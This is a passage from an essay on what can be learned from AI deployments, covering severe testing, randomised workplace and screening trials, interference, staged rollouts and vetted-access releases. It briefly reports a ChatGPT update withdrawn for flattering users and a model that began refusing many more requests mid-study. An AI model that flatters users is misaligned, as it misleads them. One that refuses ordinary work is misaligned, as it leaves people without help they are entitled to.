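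Mayo also thinks that likelihood ratios are not enough. A developer who compares complaints in forty countries will probably find one where they fell sharply, even if the new model is no better anywhere. If that country is Portugal, the hypothesis that the new model is better in Portugal fits the data very well. Mayo considers this weak evidence, because the search would probably have found such a country whether or not the model was better there. A defender of likelihood ratios can reply that a hypothesis invented to fit the data should start with low odds. On either view, one has to know how many countries the developer compared, which readers of the company's announcement may not know.

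She also objects to comparing a hypothesis with only one rival. A single white swan refutes "all swans are black", so it overwhelmingly favours "90% of swans are white" over that hypothesis. But it does little to show that the figure is 90% rather than 30%. Similarly, a drop in complaints after a release may favour "the model improved" over "nothing changed" without ruling out that users have learned what not to ask. The definition of support used here avoids this problem in principle, because it compares a hypothesis with all its alternatives. But after an uncontrolled release, people often can't say how probable the observation was under all those alternatives.

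### Exploring without a hypothesis

A severe test requires a claim to test, and on the day of a release the developer may not know which claims matter. For such cases, Schiaffonati proposes the *explorative experiment*, which investigates what an artefact built for a purpose can do in its surroundings, without a proper theory or a hypothesis to confirm or reject. The experimenter cannot control all the relevant factors from the start, and exercises some control only after the artefact is in place.

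Her example is a robot travelling from A to B. Its designers have programmed it to avoid obstacles with straight sides, but in a real building it may meet round ones. Predicting what it will do is very difficult. It may see the obstacle and choose the wrong way around it, its software may contain a bug, or it may choose correctly and then fail to follow the path it chose because its wheels slip. Ordinary software tests can find the bug but not the slippery floor, so the designers have to put the robot in the building and watch it.

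Schiaffonati describes three kinds of control that experimenters still have. They choose the questions to explore. They organise the robot's behaviour for the experiment, and can reconsider it after seeing the wheels slip. They also measure the robot's performance, analyse and explain the data, and generalise from them. She calls all this a posteriori control, or control after the fact, and presents the idea as preliminary.

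Of the three kinds of after-the-fact control, only reorganising the robot's behaviour and sending it out again resembles what Kroes means by control. An astronomer also chooses questions and analyses data, but doesn't control a supernova. Measurement is still useful because it narrows down the possible causes of a failure. If a sensor records whether the wheels turned while the robot stayed still, the designers can tell a slippery floor from a bad decision, although they controlled neither. Similarly, when an agent books the wrong flight, logs can show whether it misread the page or the airline's website failed. After-the-fact control can therefore make a deployment informative without making it a controlled experiment.

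Schiaffonati sees exploration as a way of finding patterns from which later researchers can form hypotheses. Testing those hypotheses usually requires new data. If the designers notice that the robot stumbled near three round pillars, they have a reason to suspect that round obstacles are the problem, but those three stumbles are a poor test of the suspicion because they prompted it. Sending the robot past twenty more pillars would be a much better test. OpenAI took a similar step when it turned the failures of its long-running model into new tests.

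### Learning from a system that keeps changing

The designers will probably want to improve the robot between trips. That would make the trips a design experiment in Ansell's sense, one that practitioners revise as they go. Ansell admits that such experiments lose the verifying power of controlled experiments. In *Expanding the Toolkit of Experimentation*, Ansell and Bartenberger (2014) accept that randomised trials are valuable for isolating causes, but object to making them the gold standard for every kind of experiment.

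Kroes objects that changing a system during an experiment makes it unclear what anyone has learned and what it applies to. This objection is strongest when the changes are frequent and poorly recorded. Suppose a developer revises a customer service model eight times over the summer, and complaints fall by a third. One revision may have caused the whole drop, or seven may have helped and one done harm. Customers may also have complained less because they were on holiday. The developer knows that complaints fell but could not tell another company which changes to copy.

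One remedy is to keep each version fixed for a set period. The summer then becomes a series of short experiments, one for each version. However, each version gets fewer users, and users bring habits from one version to the next. A developer that finds a dangerous fault should also repair it and start the period again, rather than leave it in place for six weeks to keep the data consistent.

Logs help even when versions change quickly. If every record includes the version, the instructions, the connected tools and the output, an investigator can work out which system made a mistake and may be able to rerun the case, as Anthropic did after the break-ins. This answers Kroes's question about *what* the developer is learning about for the model but not for the larger system, because the company's logs do not record, for example, that a customer's manager has told staff to stop filing complaints.

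Developers can also write down their predictions before each change, as OpenAI has done for some of its models. A developer who predicts that a revision will halve complaints about refunds and leave other complaints unchanged runs a real risk of being wrong. If the prediction comes true, a general summer lull is a poor explanation, since it would have reduced the other complaints too. Predicting in advance also stops the developer from searching forty countries for a favorable result. But Mayo warns that stating a hypothesis beforehand does not exclude bias, because people still select and interpret the data.

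These remedies answer much of the objection, though together they make a design experiment look more like a series of ordinary ones. Another reply is that a developer could keep revising the model and test its *method* of revision, for example by following a rule that staff review the week's complaints every Monday and correct the most common fault. The rule would stay the same as the model changed, so the rule, rather than the model, would meet Kroes's requirement that the experimental system stay the same. The developer would learn whether the rule reduces complaints but not which corrections worked, which may be enough for a company deciding how to run its service.

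### What only use can show

Mollen argues that research under real-world conditions provides knowledge about language models that benchmarks and forecasts cannot. Besides the limits already described, benchmarks may not measure what they are supposed to measure. A test of "fairness", for example, may not be based on a clear definition of fairness. Forecasters have to make predictions about complex social settings, and researchers disagree about whether better methods could ever overcome that complexity.

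Real-world research can show how a model performs where people mean to use it. New York City's public schools tested whether models could help teachers plan lessons, and the British education department tried using ChatGPT to summarise and compare training plans. Researchers can also find out what an institution has to change when it uses a model, such as who checks the output and which rules staff should follow. A benchmark cannot measure this, because the answer depends on the staff as much as on the model. Mollen adds that people can look for social effects as they emerge and find out whether a system meets moral requirements in practice.

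Some of Mollen's examples include more control than an ordinary release. In a 2023 study, researchers sent 112 Harvard students fraudulent emails written by people, by language models or by both together, and the human-written ones were far more successful. Much of the study's value comes from comparing the kinds of email. Its result describes the models of 2023 and may not hold for those of 2026. Studying a system in realistic conditions shows how it works in a particular place and time, and the findings can go out of date as quickly as the system does.

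Mollen sets aside the idea of technology as a social experiment, so the argument supports a school that runs a study before buying a chatbot. It gives much less support to a company that releases one to every school and hopes for feedback, because the benefits Mollen lists come from asking a question and collecting the answers.

Learning about a harm is also different from correcting it. Mollen doubts that developers can easily feed what they learn back into a language model, as van de Poel recommends, because a language model is harder to redesign than a toaster. This doubt is too pessimistic about developers, who do revise their models after failures, but it is right about most of their customers. A hospital that only pays for access, for example, cannot change the model and can only use it differently or stop using it. Mollen also points out that companies increasingly hold the knowledge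 that such research produces and may keep it private for commercial reasons, so the public can learn very little from a release even when its developer learns a lot.

### Making an unplanned experiment deliberate

*An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* sets out van de Poel's sixteen conditions for a responsible experiment. They are mainly ethical, but several also determine what people can learn. He derived them partly from the rules for medical research, which require a sound method and qualified experimenters. The introduction of a technology often has no single, scientifically trained experimenter, so he replaced these two rules with a clear division of responsibility for setting up, monitoring, evaluating, adapting and stopping the experiment.

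In *Assessing the artificially intelligent workplace*, Hosseini, Nyholm and colleagues (2023) apply van de Poel's conditions to warehouses. They mention that Amazon introduced robots to make its jobs better and safer, but that workers suffered serious injuries. In the table, a hypothetical company brings AI-guided robots into its warehouses, first without a plan and then in line with six of the conditions.

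| Condition | Without a plan | As a deliberate experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Managers hear of injuries when someone complains | Staff record injuries and near misses, starting months before the robots arrive |
| Stopping | The robots stay unless there is a scandal | The company decides beforehand what injury rate will end the trial |
| Containment | Robots and people share every aisle | Robots begin in aisles of their own |
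| Gradual scaling | All sites start on the same day | One site starts, and others follow if its results are good |
| Flexibility | The company scraps its old equipment | It keeps the equipment and the staff who can use it |
| Clear responsibility | The supplier and the managers each assume that the other is watching | One named person reads the records and another can halt the robots |

The robots, the workers and the uncertainty about what will happen are the same in both columns. In the unplanned version, the company could still learn from a bad accident, but it could not tell whether injuries had risen, because it has no earlier figures. According to Van de Poel, monitoring, gradual scaling and clear responsibility make learning possible. Flexibility matters because a company that has scrapped its old equipment can do little about the problems it finds.

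What the company chooses to monitor matters as much as whether it monitors. Hosseini and colleagues cite observations of robots that could not always finish their tasks alone, so workers had to help them while doing their own jobs. A company that recorded only injuries and parcels per hour would miss this extra work. Recording everything the workers do would create a different problem, because van de Poel's condition on monitoring also requires attention to privacy, and workers may reasonably object to wearing a tracker all day.

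The conditions can also conflict with the aim of testing severely. Robots that work in their own aisles will injure fewer people, but a clean record there is little evidence of how safe they are around people. The company can recover some of the lost information by counting how often a robot strays out of its aisle. Likewise, a hospital that has a doctor check every letter an AI writes should count the errors the doctor catches, not just those that reach patients.

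Van de Poel describes learning by trial and error rather than by testing hypotheses. That is a reasonable description of how most organisations learn, but the company could satisfy every row of the table and still misjudge the robots if workers are afraid to report near misses or if the trial falls in the quietest months of the year. His conditions need another, taken from Mayo, that the trial would probably have revealed the harm if it existed.

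An informative deployment therefore needs at least the following:

- a question, with a note made in advance of which results would count against the answer the developer hopes for
- a good chance of detecting the harm if it exists, which the developer has checked by planting known faults where possible
- versions that stay fixed for a set period or change by a stated rule, with records that link each result to a version
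- measurements from before the deployment, and records of other events that could explain the results
- steps small enough that people can still act on what they learn
- a named person who has to look at the results, another with the power to stop, and enough disclosure for outsiders to check the conclusions

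## Deployments with a comparison group

A company deploying an AI system can choose at random who gets it first. For four weeks in early 2024, Alibaba gave an AI assistant to about half of 5,940 customer service workers, picked at random, and withheld it from the rest. Random assignment balanced factors the company could not control, such as the workers' talents and the customers' tempers. This was a controlled experiment in the strict sense, even though it took place in a working business.

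### The outcome nobody sees

Let Y(1) be the number of problems a worker would solve per hour with an assistant, and Y(0) the number the same worker would solve without it in the same week. Statisticians call these potential outcomes. The effect of the assistant on that worker is Y(1) − Y(0). Nobody can observe this difference, because the worker spends the week either with the assistant or without it. The table gives made-up values of Y(1) and Y(0) for four workers.

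| Worker | Y(0), without | Y(1), with | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Average | 3 | 3.5 | 0.5 |

The company wants to know the average effect, which is 0.5, but it can only compare the average of Y(1) among the workers who get the assistant with the average of Y(0) among those who don't. If managers give the assistant to their best workers, C and D, the company compares 4 with 2 and concludes that the assistant adds two problems an hour. If they give it to A and B, who seem to need it most, the company compares 3 with 4 and concludes that the assistant reduces output by one problem an hour.

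There are six ways to pick two workers out of four. Four of the six pairs include one strong worker and one weak one, and each gives an estimate of exactly 0.5. The other two pairs are the two strong workers and the two weak ones. The average estimate over all six is also 0.5, so random assignment is right on average, but with only four workers it is badly wrong one time in three. With thousands of workers, such lopsided groups are very unlikely.

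The table assumes that each worker has only two potential outcomes. That is false if A does better when B has the assistant, or if the company replaces the assistant halfway through the week. The company also needs some workers who will go without the assistant. Trials of AI have had problems with all three.

### Customer service, with and without a lottery

Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) report the results of the Alibaba trial in *Generative AI in Action*. The workers handled complaints about orders on Taobao, the company's shopping platform, and all had been in the job for less than a year. The assistant suggested a diagnosis of the customer's problem and a solution, which the worker could send, edit or ignore. Workers with access identified problems 8.2% faster and finished chats 1.1% sooner. Their customer ratings rose by 0.042 on a five-point scale. But there was no detectable change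 in how often customers came back with the same problem within three days, which happened after 38% of chats.

So the customers were slightly happier, but their problems were no more likely to stay solved. A company can assign customers at random and still measure the wrong thing. If Alibaba had looked only at ratings, it would have seen a small success. OpenAI similarly got good A/B test results for a ChatGPT update that it soon withdrew for flattering users.

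These are the effects of having *access* to the assistant. On an average day, workers with access used its suggestions in about 29% of their chats, and 17.9% of them never used it at all. Comparing users with non-users would reintroduce the selection bias that the lottery had removed, because workers with lower ratings tended to use the assistant more. Ni and colleagues instead use the random assignment to estimate the effect of use. The simplest version of this calculation divides the effect of access by the increase in use, which gives 0.042 ÷ 0.29, or about 0.15 points for a worker who goes from never using the suggestions to using them in every chat. This assumes that access makes no difference to workers who ignore the suggestions, and the trial data supported that assumption.

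The average also masked a decline among the fifth of workers with the best ratings before the trial. Their ratings fell, and more of their customers came back for further help. Ni and colleagues suspect that the assistant disrupted how these workers handled several chats at once. Searching several subgroups can turn up such a pattern by chance, but an earlier study at a different company also found a small decline in quality among the most skilled workers.

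*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) covers 5,172 support workers, most of them in the Philippines, who answered technical questions for a seller of business software. Their assistant was built on GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. For most of the rollout, access was not assigned at random. Only two people could train the staff, the budget limited the number of places, and managers decided whom to send and when. About 5% of a typical team had the assistant in October 2020, and about 70% had it by January 2021. The comparison was possible because trainers were in short supply, so this was a natural experiment rather than a controlled one.

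Workers with the assistant solved 2.5 problems an hour, while those who never got it solved 1.7. But the first group had already been solving 2.0 an hour before getting the assistant. To account for this existing difference, Brynjolfsson and colleagues used a method called difference-in-differences. They measured how much each worker improved after getting the assistant and subtracted the improvement over the same months among workers who did not yet have it. After also adjusting for experience in the job, they found a gain of 0.30 problems an hour, or 15%.

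The method works only if the two groups would otherwise have improved at the same rate. If managers chose the people who were already improving fastest to start first, the 15% estimate is too high. As a check, Brynjolfsson and colleagues replaced each worker's own start date with the earliest start date in that worker's team, which depends less on a manager's opinion of the individual. The estimated gain rose to 0.55 an hour. This is some evidence that managers' choices did not create the effect, but its size remains uncertain.

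The company had also run a small pilot in which it randomly chose which of about 50 workers got the assistant. The researchers did not know who was in the control group, so they had to compare the treated workers with everyone else. They therefore learned less from the pilot, which began as a controlled experiment, than from the rest of the deployment, which nobody had designed as a study. This counts against the sceptic's last step, that little can be learned from a deployment if it is not a controlled experiment.

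Still, a lottery for places in the training sessions would have cost the company almost nothing and removed the doubt about its managers. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, interviewed 16 experts who had run trials, nearly all randomised, of how language models affect people's performance. One expert called phased rollouts an underused opportunity, because companies often cannot supply everyone at once anyway.

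Neither customer service study provides much evidence about the long run. Alibaba gave the assistant to all its staff the day after the trial ended, which left no comparison group from then on. Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed workers for longer but had no data on wages or later hiring. They did find some carry-over, since workers still performed better during outages than they had before they first used the software.

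### Programmers and radiologists

Three companies have run randomised trials of GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code as a programmer types. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combines the results from Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed manufacturer. According to DX's *Copilot's impact on productivity*, Microsoft withheld the tool from its control group for seven months and Accenture for four. The manufacturer gave it to everyone within two months, but some teams got it six weeks before others.

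Among 4,867 programmers studied at three large companies over several months, those who used Copilot completed 26% more tasks. The standard error was 10.3 percentage points, so the plausible range runs from about 6% to 46%, or from a small benefit to a very large one. The effect was hard to measure because programmers' output varies widely from week to week and many of those with access did not use Copilot. The count of completed tasks also doesn't measure the quality of the code, and it could have risen because programmers split their work into smaller pieces.

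The trials also tested an old product. They took place in 2022 and 2023 with a version of Copilot that ran on GPT-3.5 (InfoQ, 2024). Current systems can take on a whole programming task, which is a different intervention from finishing a line of code.

A larger trial, in medicine, produced a more precise result. In the MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women in Sweden's breast screening programme to one of two ways of reading their X-rays. In the control group, two radiologists read each X-ray. In the other group, AI software first gave each X-ray a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist then read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10 (AusDoc, *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*).

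The final results appeared in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, by Jessie Gommers and colleagues. Their main measure was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due. A higher rate would suggest that the AI was causing radiologists to miss tumours. HealthDay (2026) gives the rates as 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* adds that radiologists in the AI group had 44% less reading to do and found 29% more cancers.

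In MASAI, a non-inferiority trial, the researchers set out to show that AI-supported reading was not worse than the usual method by more than a margin fixed in advance, and they did. The headline that AI "cuts" interval cancers by 12% is a stronger claim. With about 53,000 women in each group, the two rates correspond to roughly 82 and 93 interval cancers, and chance could easily produce a difference of 11. The evidence that AI saves work without missing more cancers is much better than the evidence that it prevents missed cancers.

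MASAI meets most of the sceptic's requirements. Researchers controlled who received the intervention, compared it with a real alternative, and chose a measure that could have produced an unfavourable result. They also tested one identifiable product, Transpara 1.7.0 (Hall, 2026, *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact*). The trial does not show whether fewer women will die, or whether radiologists who have relied on the scores for ten years will still read mammograms well without them.

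### When the treatment reaches the comparison group

An untreated group shows what would have happened without a system only if the system does not affect that group. Interference occurs when one person's treatment changes another person's outcome. In a vaccine trial, for instance, unvaccinated people catch the disease less often because their vaccinated neighbours do not pass it on.

In an office, a programmer who learns a trick from an AI may teach it to a colleague in the control group. Paskov and colleagues call this a spillover and distinguish it from contamination, in which people in the control group use the AI themselves. Contamination is a particular problem with chatbots because anyone with a phone can open one, whereas a patient who doesn't get the drug in a clinical trial usually has no other way to obtain it. When the AI helps, both spillover and contamination improve the control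 group's results and make the AI look less useful than it is.

When the two groups compete, comparing them can exaggerate what the AI would do if everyone had it. If an AI helps some job applicants write better letters, they may get interviews that would otherwise have gone to applicants without it. The gap between the groups then includes the second group's loss as well as the first group's gain.

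The usual remedy for interference between people is to assign whole groups. If people influence only colleagues in their own office, a company can give the AI to some offices and withhold it from others. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) advises researchers to match the unit they randomise to the pattern of interference. *Fostering the Ecosystem of AI for Social Impact* (Wilder and Zhou, 2025) points out that some systems can only be assigned to whole groups, because a hospital or school may be unable to limit an algorithm to particular people. But assigning whole groups leaves fewer units to randomise. If 6,000 workers sit in twelve offices, there are only twelve units, and one unusually good office can distort the result.

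*The Effects of Generative AI on High Skilled Work*, an entry in the AEA RCT Registry, describes the design of the Copilot trials. Microsoft assigned the tool by whole team in half of its teams and by individual in the other half. Comparing the two halves could show whether programmers without Copilot do better when their teammates have it.

Researchers can also look for a comparison group further away. *Identification and Estimation of Staggered Difference-in-Differences with Network Spillovers* (2026) does this for community health centres in the United States, which can affect people in neighbouring counties. It compares counties that got a centre with counties that never did and were more than 75 miles from any place that had one. The centres reduced deaths, and centres in other counties also had a detectable effect. Distance helps isolate the comparison group because patients have to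 travel to a clinic, but it helps less with a chatbot, which people can use without travelling.

### Forecasting a full release from a partial one

A company deciding whether to release a system to everyone needs to know the *total treatment effect*, which is the average outcome if everyone has the system minus the average outcome if nobody does. Under interference, this effect can differ greatly from the gap in average outcomes between treated and untreated people in a trial.

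Suppose a job site tests an AI that writes applications, and counts the employer replies each person gets per 100 applications. Applicants with the AI get more replies than those without it, but as AI-written letters become more common, employers read fewer of them. Let the average number of replies be 10 + 6p − 8p², where p is the share of applicants who have the AI. The table shows one way this average could arise.

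| Share with the AI | Replies to those with it | Replies to those without it | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 10 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 17 | 9.8 | 10.52 |
| 0.2 | 16 | 9.6 | 10.88 |
| 1 | 8 | – | 8 |

When a fifth of applicants have the AI, those with it get 16 replies each and those without it get 9.6, so an ordinary trial would show a gain of 6.4 replies. The average across all applicants has also risen at each step of the rollout so far. But if everyone has the AI, each applicant gets 8 replies, two fewer than if nobody had it.

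*Staggered Rollout Designs Enable Causal Inference Under Interference Without Network Knowledge* (Cortez, Eichhorn and Yu, 2022) shows how a company could estimate the average outcome if everyone had an AI system before releasing it to everyone. The company would give the system to a random group, measure the average outcome for the whole population, enlarge the group at random and measure again. It would then fit a curve relating the average outcome to the share of people with the system, and extend that curve to 100%. The company does not need to know who influences whom, but it does need a limit on how many people's treatments can interact. If outcomes depend on combinations of at most β people's treatments, the curve is a polynomial of degree β, and β + 1 measurements determine it. For a feature that puts up to five people in an online room together, β might be 5, which would require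 six measurements.

The curve for the job site has degree 2, so three measurements are enough. Writing F(p) for the average at share p, the quadratic through the points at 0, 0.1 and 0.2 gives

F(1) = 36 × F(0) − 80 × F(0.1) + 45 × F(0.2)

With exact averages, this is 360 − 841.6 + 489.6 = 8, the correct answer. The company would learn from two small steps, both of which looked beneficial, that a full release is harmful.

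The formula multiplies the middle measurement by 80, so an error of 0.05, or about half a percent, changes the forecast by 4. If the company measures 10.57 instead of 10.52, its forecast falls from 8 to 4. If it measures 10.47, the forecast rises to 12, which turns a loss of two replies into a gain of two and reverses the decision.

Cortez and colleagues acknowledge that forecasts from a small treated share are highly sensitive to error. Larger steps reduce this sensitivity. With measurements at shares of 0, 0.25 and 0.5, the formula multiplies the middle measurement by only 8, so the same error moves the forecast by 0.4. But half the applicants would then have the AI, so the company would have to take much of the risk it was trying to avoid before it could reliably forecast the effects of a full release.

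Without such a forecast, a company could expand much further before noticing anything wrong. In this example, the average outcome for applicants rises until 37.5% of them have the AI, and falls below its starting value only when more than 75% do. A company that kept expanding as long as applicants were better off on average than before the launch would have no reason to stop until it reached that point.

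The company also has to choose the right curve shape. A straight line through the averages at 0 and 0.2 predicts 14.4 replies after full release. Cortez and colleagues generally exclude thresholds, such as employers abandoning written applications once most of them come from an AI. They also assume that the network of influence stays the same during the rollout, but employers may take a year to change how they hire. If the job site finishes its three steps in a fortnight, it will measure only employers' responses in that fortnight.

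Cortez and colleagues tested their method on simulated networks. *Analysis of Two-Stage Rollout Designs with Clustering for Causal Inference* (2024) finds that even partial knowledge of who influences whom may improve the estimates, because the company can give the treatment to connected people together. *Validating Causal Message Passing Against Network-Aware Methods on Real Experiments* (2026) uses real data to compare methods of forecasting the effect of a full release. It also separates the effect on people who can receive a treatment from the effect on those who cannot. On the job site, those who cannot would include the employers, who have to read the letters.

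### Treatments that change during the trial

AI developers routinely alter their models, so a model can change during a study, unlike a pill in a drug trial. One expert interviewed by Paskov and colleagues was preparing a cybersecurity study when the model began to refuse many more requests, although its name stayed the same. The researchers could no longer get the earlier version.

If the product is updated during the study, the harm to the comparison depends on who gets the update. If only some of the treated group get it, the researchers are averaging over two treatments in unknown proportions. If the whole treated group switches on the same day, the comparison with the control group is still fair, but it measures the effect of a changing product. An employer may want to know that effect, since its staff will also use a changing product. It is less useful to a regulator deciding whether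 a particular model is safe.

Kelly and colleagues recommend keeping the same version for the length of the trial, which outside researchers can do only if the provider cooperates. Even then, newer models can come out before the trial ends. In the summer of 2025, the research group Active Site randomly divided 153 people with little laboratory experience into two groups. Both groups spent eight weeks attempting tasks involved in making a virus, one with language models and the other with only the internet. The models made no significant difference to how many people completed the core tasks. According to a post published by METR, the independent evaluation organisation, developers launched four new leading models while the trial was running.

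The result was worth having because it surprised most of the experts who had tried to predict it, but it describes the models of mid-2025. The post notes that developers often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, and proposes regular trials, perhaps two a year, to check whether the quicker tests are still reliable. This would work only where a developer can tighten a model's safeguards after release if the results are bad, so a trial that finishes six months late would be little help for a model with open weights.

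### The disappearing comparison group

METR (2026) has had trouble finding programmers who will work without AI. In its first trial, in early 2025, experienced programmers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. METR began a second trial with 57 programmers in August 2025, but by February 2026 had concluded that the data were unreliable.

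More programmers were refusing to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part said they were holding back some tasks for the same reason. One said they avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to accept the restriction.

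Suppose a programmer has ten tasks. Six take five hours each, with or without AI. The other four each take twenty hours without AI and two with it. Doing all ten takes 110 hours without AI and 38 with it, a saving of 65%. If the programmer submits only the first six to a randomized trial, the trial will find no saving. The random assignment has worked, and the result is correct for those six tasks, but they are the ones on which AI saves the least time.

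In the second trial's raw results, programmers who had been in the first trial took 18% less time with AI and new recruits took 4% less, but both uncertainty ranges included zero. METR thinks the true savings were probably larger. Some programmers also failed to finish tasks that were randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. This threatens the comparison even for the tasks in the trial, because the finished tasks in the two groups may no longer be similar.

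METR is considering shorter, more intensive trials, possibly with higher pay, and trials in which everyone gets the same fixed tasks. It could also assign each programmer to use AI on every task or on none. That design would stop programmers from holding back particular tasks, but METR expects even more of them would decline to join.

A company can still compare a new model with the previous one after everyone has adopted AI, since few people will refuse to keep using last month's version. But a series of such trials can miss a gradual change. Suppose each of ten successive models lowers pupils' scores on tests taken without AI by 1%, too little for a trial to detect. No trial would find significant harm, but scores would have fallen by almost 10% in total. One of the experts Paskov and colleagues interviewed calls this the "boiling frog" problem. To detect the decline, someone would have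 to keep a group without AI for years, or at least have scores from before AI arrived and keep giving the same test.

### Questions that suit a comparison group

*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) divides the evaluation of AI into three layers: what a system can do, what happens when people use it, and how it affects institutions and society. Developers can study the first layer without deploying anything. Randomised deployments are best suited to the second. The table shows what makes them harder to use for broader questions.

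| Question | What to assign at random | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Does an assistant help staff solve customers' problems? | Workers or teams | Workers keep what they have learned from it |
| Does AI-supported screening miss more tumours? | Patients | Researchers must wait years for the answer |
| Do pupils learn less when their school provides a chatbot? | Schools | Pupils in the other schools use chatbots at home |
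| Does AI reduce translators' pay? | Whole labour markets | Clients can hire translators anywhere |
| Does AI-made propaganda change who wins elections? | Countries | There are few of them, and propaganda crosses borders |

Trials have already answered the first two questions well. Both questions concern a particular task or a local harm, researchers can measure the outcome in each person, and one person's treatment has little effect on another's result. Questions about harms can meet these conditions as well as questions about benefits. MASAI could have shown that AI-supported reading was dangerous, and a bank could use the same design to test whether a chatbot leads its customers into debt.

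Schools are harder to study, but an education ministry could assign some whole schools to use a chatbot and others to go without, and record how much pupils in both groups use chatbots at home. This would measure the effect of the school's chatbot on pupils who may already have another, which is what the ministry needs to know when deciding whether to buy it. It would not show how chatbots in general have affected that generation.

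This design mostly cannot measure AI's effects on translators' pay or elections. The method of Cortez and colleagues does not solve the problem, because it guarantees that errors shrink in larger populations only when each person is affected by relatively few others, and in a labour market or an election almost everyone affects everyone else. Occasionally a government creates a comparison between countries, as Italy did when it temporarily banned ChatGPT in 2023, but one country is a very small treated group. Otherwise researchers have to compare the years before and after a release. Wilder and Zhou recommend at least extending the earlier trend forward and measuring the change against it, since pay that was already falling before the release would probably have kept falling.

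Experiments can still test parts of these larger questions. Researchers can show an AI-written political advertisement to randomly chosen voters and count how many change their minds. They cannot calculate the effect on an election by applying that result to the whole electorate. The other parties would respond with their own advertisements, and voters who had seen hundreds of advertisements might stop believing any of them.

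## Staged release and supervised pilots

A developer without a comparison group can still avoid releasing a system to everyone at once. In a staged release, it gives the system to larger and larger groups, or releases stronger and stronger versions, and decides after each stage whether to continue. A company that adds a tenth of its users every day, whatever happens, isn't doing a staged release, because it never makes that decision. Its schedule only limits the load on its servers.

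Developers can widen the group of users over time, for example by giving security specialists access before the public. They can release a weaker version of a system before a stronger one. They can also keep the users and the system the same but relax human supervision. For example, a doctor might at first approve every prescription an AI writes and later read only a sample.

Developers learn different things depending on whether they change who uses the system, how capable it is, or how closely people supervise it. Releasing the same system to a wider group shows how it performs with more kinds of people. Releasing a weaker version first provides evidence about a stronger one only if the two fail in similar ways. Supervision lets people count a system's mistakes before they harm anyone, but it also hides what would have happened without it.

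### GPT-2, released by size

In 2019, OpenAI released GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months, from weakest to strongest. The model could continue a passage of text coherently, and OpenAI feared that people would use it to write fake news, impersonate others by email and automate abuse on social media.

| Month in 2019 | Parameters | Published alongside the model |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | OpenAI's announcement of all four sizes |
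| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four sizes, to help others detect machine-written text |
| August | 774 million | A first report on misuse and social effects |
| November | 1.5 billion | An updated report |

*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI watched for misuse of GPT-2 between release stages. OpenAI divided possible abusers into amateurs, competent programmers who might build a spam tool, and well-funded groups such as state agencies. It monitored websites and anonymous forums where people had previously organised disinformation and hate campaigns. It found people discussing misuse of GPT-2, but no direct misuse and only a few explicit plans. The discussion had declined by mid-May, and those taking part seemed to know little about machine learning.

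This search was a fairly severe test for misuse by amateurs, who tend to plan in public, but a weak one for misuse by governments. Solaiman and colleagues conceded that they could not rule out misuse by groups that are hard to observe. Even if nobody misused the small model in the early stages, that may have been because it was too poor to be worth misusing, so a model twelve times its size could still be misused. OpenAI partly made up for this by giving outside researchers early access to the larger versions. A group at Cornell University studied how easily the models' text misled readers, and one at the Middlebury Institute studied how extremists might use the models.

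Meanwhile, OpenAI was losing control over whether people could get such a model. Students at Brown University built and published a similar one, partly to show that it could be done. A student in Munich built another but decided not to publish it. Salesforce released a large language model of its own. By November, OpenAI had concluded that secrecy would no longer work, because motivated people could reproduce the largest GPT-2 even if the company didn't publish it.

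Secrecy can also fail much faster. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on a hosted service before publishing the weights. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that somebody leaked the weights twelve days later. It adds that stages have no standard length, and that substantial research on social effects takes weeks, months or sometimes years.

### Vetted users first

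In 2026 the leading American developers staged the release of their most capable models mainly by choosing who could use them. In April Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organisations that maintain essential software access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations on 2 June, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. A week later it released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to its vetted partners. These are the same model, but Fable 5 has filters that send requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that the company kept this division for its next versions in September.

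OpenAI also began with vetted users. Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* describes a limited first rollout to security companies and researchers. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) sets out the three levels of access that existed by May. Ordinary users got GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards, verified defenders got a version that refused less, and a small group protecting critical infrastructure got GPT-5.5-Cyber, which would even attack a live system if the user was authorized to test it. OpenAI had trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to be more permissive and did not expect it to be much more capable, so the levels differ more in what the model refuses than in its capabilities.

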